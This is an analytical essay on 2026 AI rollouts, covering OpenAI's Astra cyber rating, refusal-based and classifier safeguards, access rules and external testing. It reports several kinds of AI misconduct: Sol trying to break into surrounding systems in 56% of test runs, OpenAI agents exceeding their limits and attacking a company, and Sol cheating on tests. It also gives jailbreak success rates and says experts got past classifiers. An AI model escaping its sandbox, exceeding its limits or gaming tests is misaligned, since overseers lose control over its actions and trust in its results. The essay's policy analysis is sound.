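On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, based on experts' assessments and test results from the previous few days. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection of its weights.

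More evidence followed over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits, which Sol had failed to do. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

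In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and in a set of jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got past this layer of safeguards therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. However, Astra is the more capable model, so each success could be more useful to an attacker. If Astra were about five times as useful as Sol for an attack, that would cancel the improvement in refusals.

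OpenAI also tested whether Astra would act outside its limits without a malicious user. In a simulated cyber test, models given a difficult task could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra tried it in none. If there had been 100 runs, for example, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate for Astra of up to about 3%, but the difference from Sol is far too large to be noise. OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

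Astra's release began on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work.

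| Date in 2026 | Step | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | None; this is a test result |
| 7 August | It pauses work that does not meet the new security requirements | Structural, but ends when technical conditions are met |
| August | It adds isolated test environments, refusal training and monitors | Technical |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient | Use of existing decision rights |
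| From 3 September | The general version refuses advanced cyber requests | Technical |
| From 3 September | Selected testers get fuller access | Access rule |

### Did the Critical level change OpenAI's decisions?

The timing is good evidence that governance affected how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI restricted its work within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, and it says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved the safeguards. By contrast, there is no public record of Anthropic's old pause pledge changing a release date in 29 months.

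But OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because in July its AI agents had acted outside their limits during a test and attacked another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI might have done much of the same work on Astra without a framework, and might have done less if the incident had not happened, even with a framework in place.

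The length of the delay is also unknown. The release began 27 days after the 7 August announcement, but OpenAI never published an earlier release date, and some of that time would have gone into ordinary preparation. Unlike the government's request, the gate did not produce a visible gap between when the model was ready and when the public could use it.

OpenAI also announced the Critical rating only when it was ready to declare the safeguards sufficient. The public therefore never saw OpenAI withhold a model it had rated Critical for lack of safeguards, which would have been a more convincing test of the framework. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, which suggests that tests can stop a release, though that decision did not concern the Critical level.

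### Access rules that depend on safeguards

In the Astra rollout, the access rule and the safeguards depend on each other. If OpenAI had no filter for cyber requests, it would have nothing to relax for trusted testers and could only give people the whole model or none of it. A filter without exceptions would block many defenders, who often need to do the same things as attackers, such as searching a company's network for flaws.

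GPT-5.6 already had a similar arrangement after its public release. Individuals could verify their identity, and organisations could apply for their teams, to get more help with tasks such as analysing malicious software. They had to add extra security to their accounts, and OpenAI still monitored them and blocked the most dangerous requests. With Astra, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky.

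This makes it hard to tell how much of a low misuse rate is due to the filter and how much to the vetting. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of misuse by ordinary users, while verified users have a weaker filter but rarely misuse the model. The overall rate would be low because of the filter in the first group and the vetting in the second. An access rule like this can also last longer than a waiting period. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to preview users for 13 days, but it has announced no end date for the restrictions on Astra's advanced cyber functions.

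### What a safeguard adds: Anthropic's classifiers

A safeguard's effect is far easier to measure than an access rule's, because researchers can give the same model the same prompts with the safeguard on and off. Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented example. One checks what the user asks, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if it becomes dangerous. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

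In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts about chemical, biological and similar weapons on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. The new system runs a first check that takes little compute on all conversations, and a more compute-intensive check only on suspicious ones.

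| | No classifiers | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% | Not tested in the same way |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | None | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Additional computing cost | None | 23.7% | About 1% |

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is a reduction of about 95%, and with 10,000 prompts the sampling error is under half a percentage point. The 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless requests was not statistically significant, so the first version may have refused hardly any more of them. For the newer version, Anthropic relied on human testers, who spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. This is a good result, but it can't be compared directly with the 4.4%, because that figure came from automatically generated prompts rather than skilled people.

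The cost of a safeguard affects deployment as well as profit, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep one that adds 1% to its computing bill than one that adds almost a quarter. Fewer mistaken refusals also mean less need for exceptions and for an access rule to manage them.

These figures may not apply directly to Astra, for two reasons. First, dangerous requests are harder to tell from harmless ones in cybersecurity than in weapons research, because defenders and attackers use the same methods. Second, artificial attempts do not adapt as a determined person would. When Anthropic invited the public to beat an early version of its classifiers in February 2025, four people got through all the levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The UK institute also succeeded repeatedly against GPT-5.6. Classifiers probably stop most casual misuse, but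 a small number of experts can still get past them.

The experiment also measures only what the model will produce, and not how much harm people would have done with the answers.

### Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek

Other developers combined access rules and safeguards differently in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. The difference in safeguards is technical, but deciding which customers may use the less restricted version is an access rule. If Anthropic gives that version to customers it trusts, comparing the amount of misuse in the two versions would not reveal the effect of the safeguards, even though the underlying model is the same. Those customers would misuse either version less than the general public would.

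On 30 September, Google announced that it would release Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). From the outside, this resembles the GPT-5.6 preview more than the Astra rollout, because most people got no version of the model. The restriction will have given Google time for technical work if it improves the safeguards before a public release, but will only have delayed the release if the model and safeguards stay the same.

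DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, set conditions for doing so in December 2026. Such conditions matter more for an open developer than for OpenAI or Google because, as with GPT-2, the developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, and users can strip out the safeguards trained into it. It is too early to tell whether the policy will keep any model from being published, but it could affect how much time other companies gain by delaying their own models.

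### What 13 days can buy

A delay keeps a capability away from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Open models are the most important alternative because anyone can run them without the developer's filters. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two leading models.

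If an open model takes four to seven months to match GPT-5.6, the 13-day preview will have removed about 6% to 11% of the period in which attackers had to rely on OpenAI or another closed developer.

The same figures allow a rough comparison with safeguards. Suppose people would misuse a model at a constant rate for 122 days, after which an equally good open model appears and OpenAI's restrictions no longer matter. A delay of *d* days prevents *d* days of misuse. A safeguard that stops a share *s* of misuse prevents *s* × 122 days' worth. The two are equal when

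*s* = *d* ÷ 122 = 13 ÷ 122 ≈ 11%

A safeguard that stopped 11% of misuse for four months would therefore prevent as much misuse as the 13-day preview. Over seven months, it would need to stop only 6%. A safeguard that stopped half of misuse for four months would prevent as much as a 61-day delay.

This comparison understates the value of the delay in one respect. Safeguards mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them, while a closed list of customers also keeps out experts. Experts are likely to do the most damage, and the UK institute showed that they could get past GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. Withholding access for 13 days could therefore do more to prevent misuse by experts than months of filtering.

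A delay also helps if defenders use it well. The 20 or so organisations in the preview could search their own systems for flaws before attackers had the same tool. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so this head start could have been useful. But most of the world's defenders were not in the preview, and 13 days is a short time to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it.

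How far open models lag behind closed ones is uncertain. An average over many tasks may be misleading for the few abilities that matter most to attackers, and the lag could change quickly if a leading open developer stopped publishing its best models. Open developers may also learn from closed models, by studying what they can do or training on their answers. If so, delaying a closed model would also delay its open rivals a little, and a 13-day delay would help somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

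### Who sets and grades the tests

The most common objection to capability-gated rollouts is that developers write the tests, run them and interpret the results, as OpenAI did with Astra. The company's 20-flaw test was internal, and the general public could not try the model before release.

In OpenAI's defence, several outside organisations tested GPT-5.6, and the company published unfavourable results. These include the UK institute's jailbreaks and METR's finding that Sol cheated unusually often in tests of its software skills, so often that METR did not consider its measurement of those skills robust. But OpenAI chose whom to invite and wrote the summaries of their work, and no outside tester could stop the release.

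Rating Astra as Critical also led to delays, a more restrictive product and complaints from legitimate users, which OpenAI could have avoided by rating the model High. But customers learned from the rating that Astra was the most powerful cyber model OpenAI had ever made. In 2019, critics accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. Astra's test results are much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had then, so publicity is unlikely to be the main reason for the rating.

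Developers can also change the thresholds. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a substantially different one in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge when it became too burdensome. There is no sign that OpenAI moved the cyber thresholds for Astra. In September it applied the same definition of Critical that appears in the GPT-5.6 cards from June and July. But that definition still has to be interpreted, and the key step was OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard has no numerical definition. A refusal rate of 91.5% was enough for Astra, but there is no public rule for whether 80% would have been.

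Some revisions are reasonable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced some tests of whether models can speed up AI research, because newer models had nearly reached the maximum score or some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable. Keeping those tests would have made the gate less informative. But outsiders struggle to tell a necessary update from a convenient one, which is a good argument for having someone other than the developer approve such changes.

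### Who gets in first

Limited access tends to favour organisations that are already well connected. A bank or software company can negotiate with OpenAI and the US government, while a small hospital with an outdated network is unlikely to be chosen as a trusted partner, though it may need more help. During the GPT-5.6 preview, partners also had an advantage over their competitors for 13 days.

This objection is stronger for the government's list than for OpenAI's usual programmes, because applicants could not know what criteria the government was using. By July, individuals could verify their identity and request trusted access to GPT-5.6. That process is more open, though a wrongly rejected applicant may have little recourse. There are no public figures on who applied or was turned down, so nobody can tell how much large customers benefited.

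In a short preview, the unfairness is probably acceptable if the delay prevents serious harm. The unfairness matters more with Astra's advanced cyber functions and with Gemini 4 Argon, where the restriction could last for months. Developers may also come to like an arrangement that lets them sell their best models to a few large customers, whether or not the danger still justifies it.

### No release had a control group

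Neither release shows how much harm would have occurred without the restrictions. The 13-day preview is especially uninformative about misuse, because it was almost certain to pass without any, however dangerous the model was. If one customer in 1,000 would misuse the model, a random group of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including one, and these 20 were chosen because they seemed trustworthy.

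GPT-5.6 and Astra are also poor comparisons for each other. Attackers might misuse Astra more because it is more capable, or less because of its better safeguards or its access rules. More people were watching for misuse by September. As with GPT-2, a proper comparison would need a similar model released without restrictions.

Developers could learn more about the effects of their access rules by randomizing the order in which they admit customers. If 2,000 verified defenders apply for fuller access and OpenAI can admit only 1,000 this month, it could choose them at random. All 2,000 would have passed the same checks and be using the same model, so OpenAI could attribute a difference between the groups to the access rule. It could compare how many flaws each group repaired, how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work and how many accounts its monitors flagged. The experiment would show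 what defenders lose by waiting, although serious misuse would still be too rare among vetted users to measure.
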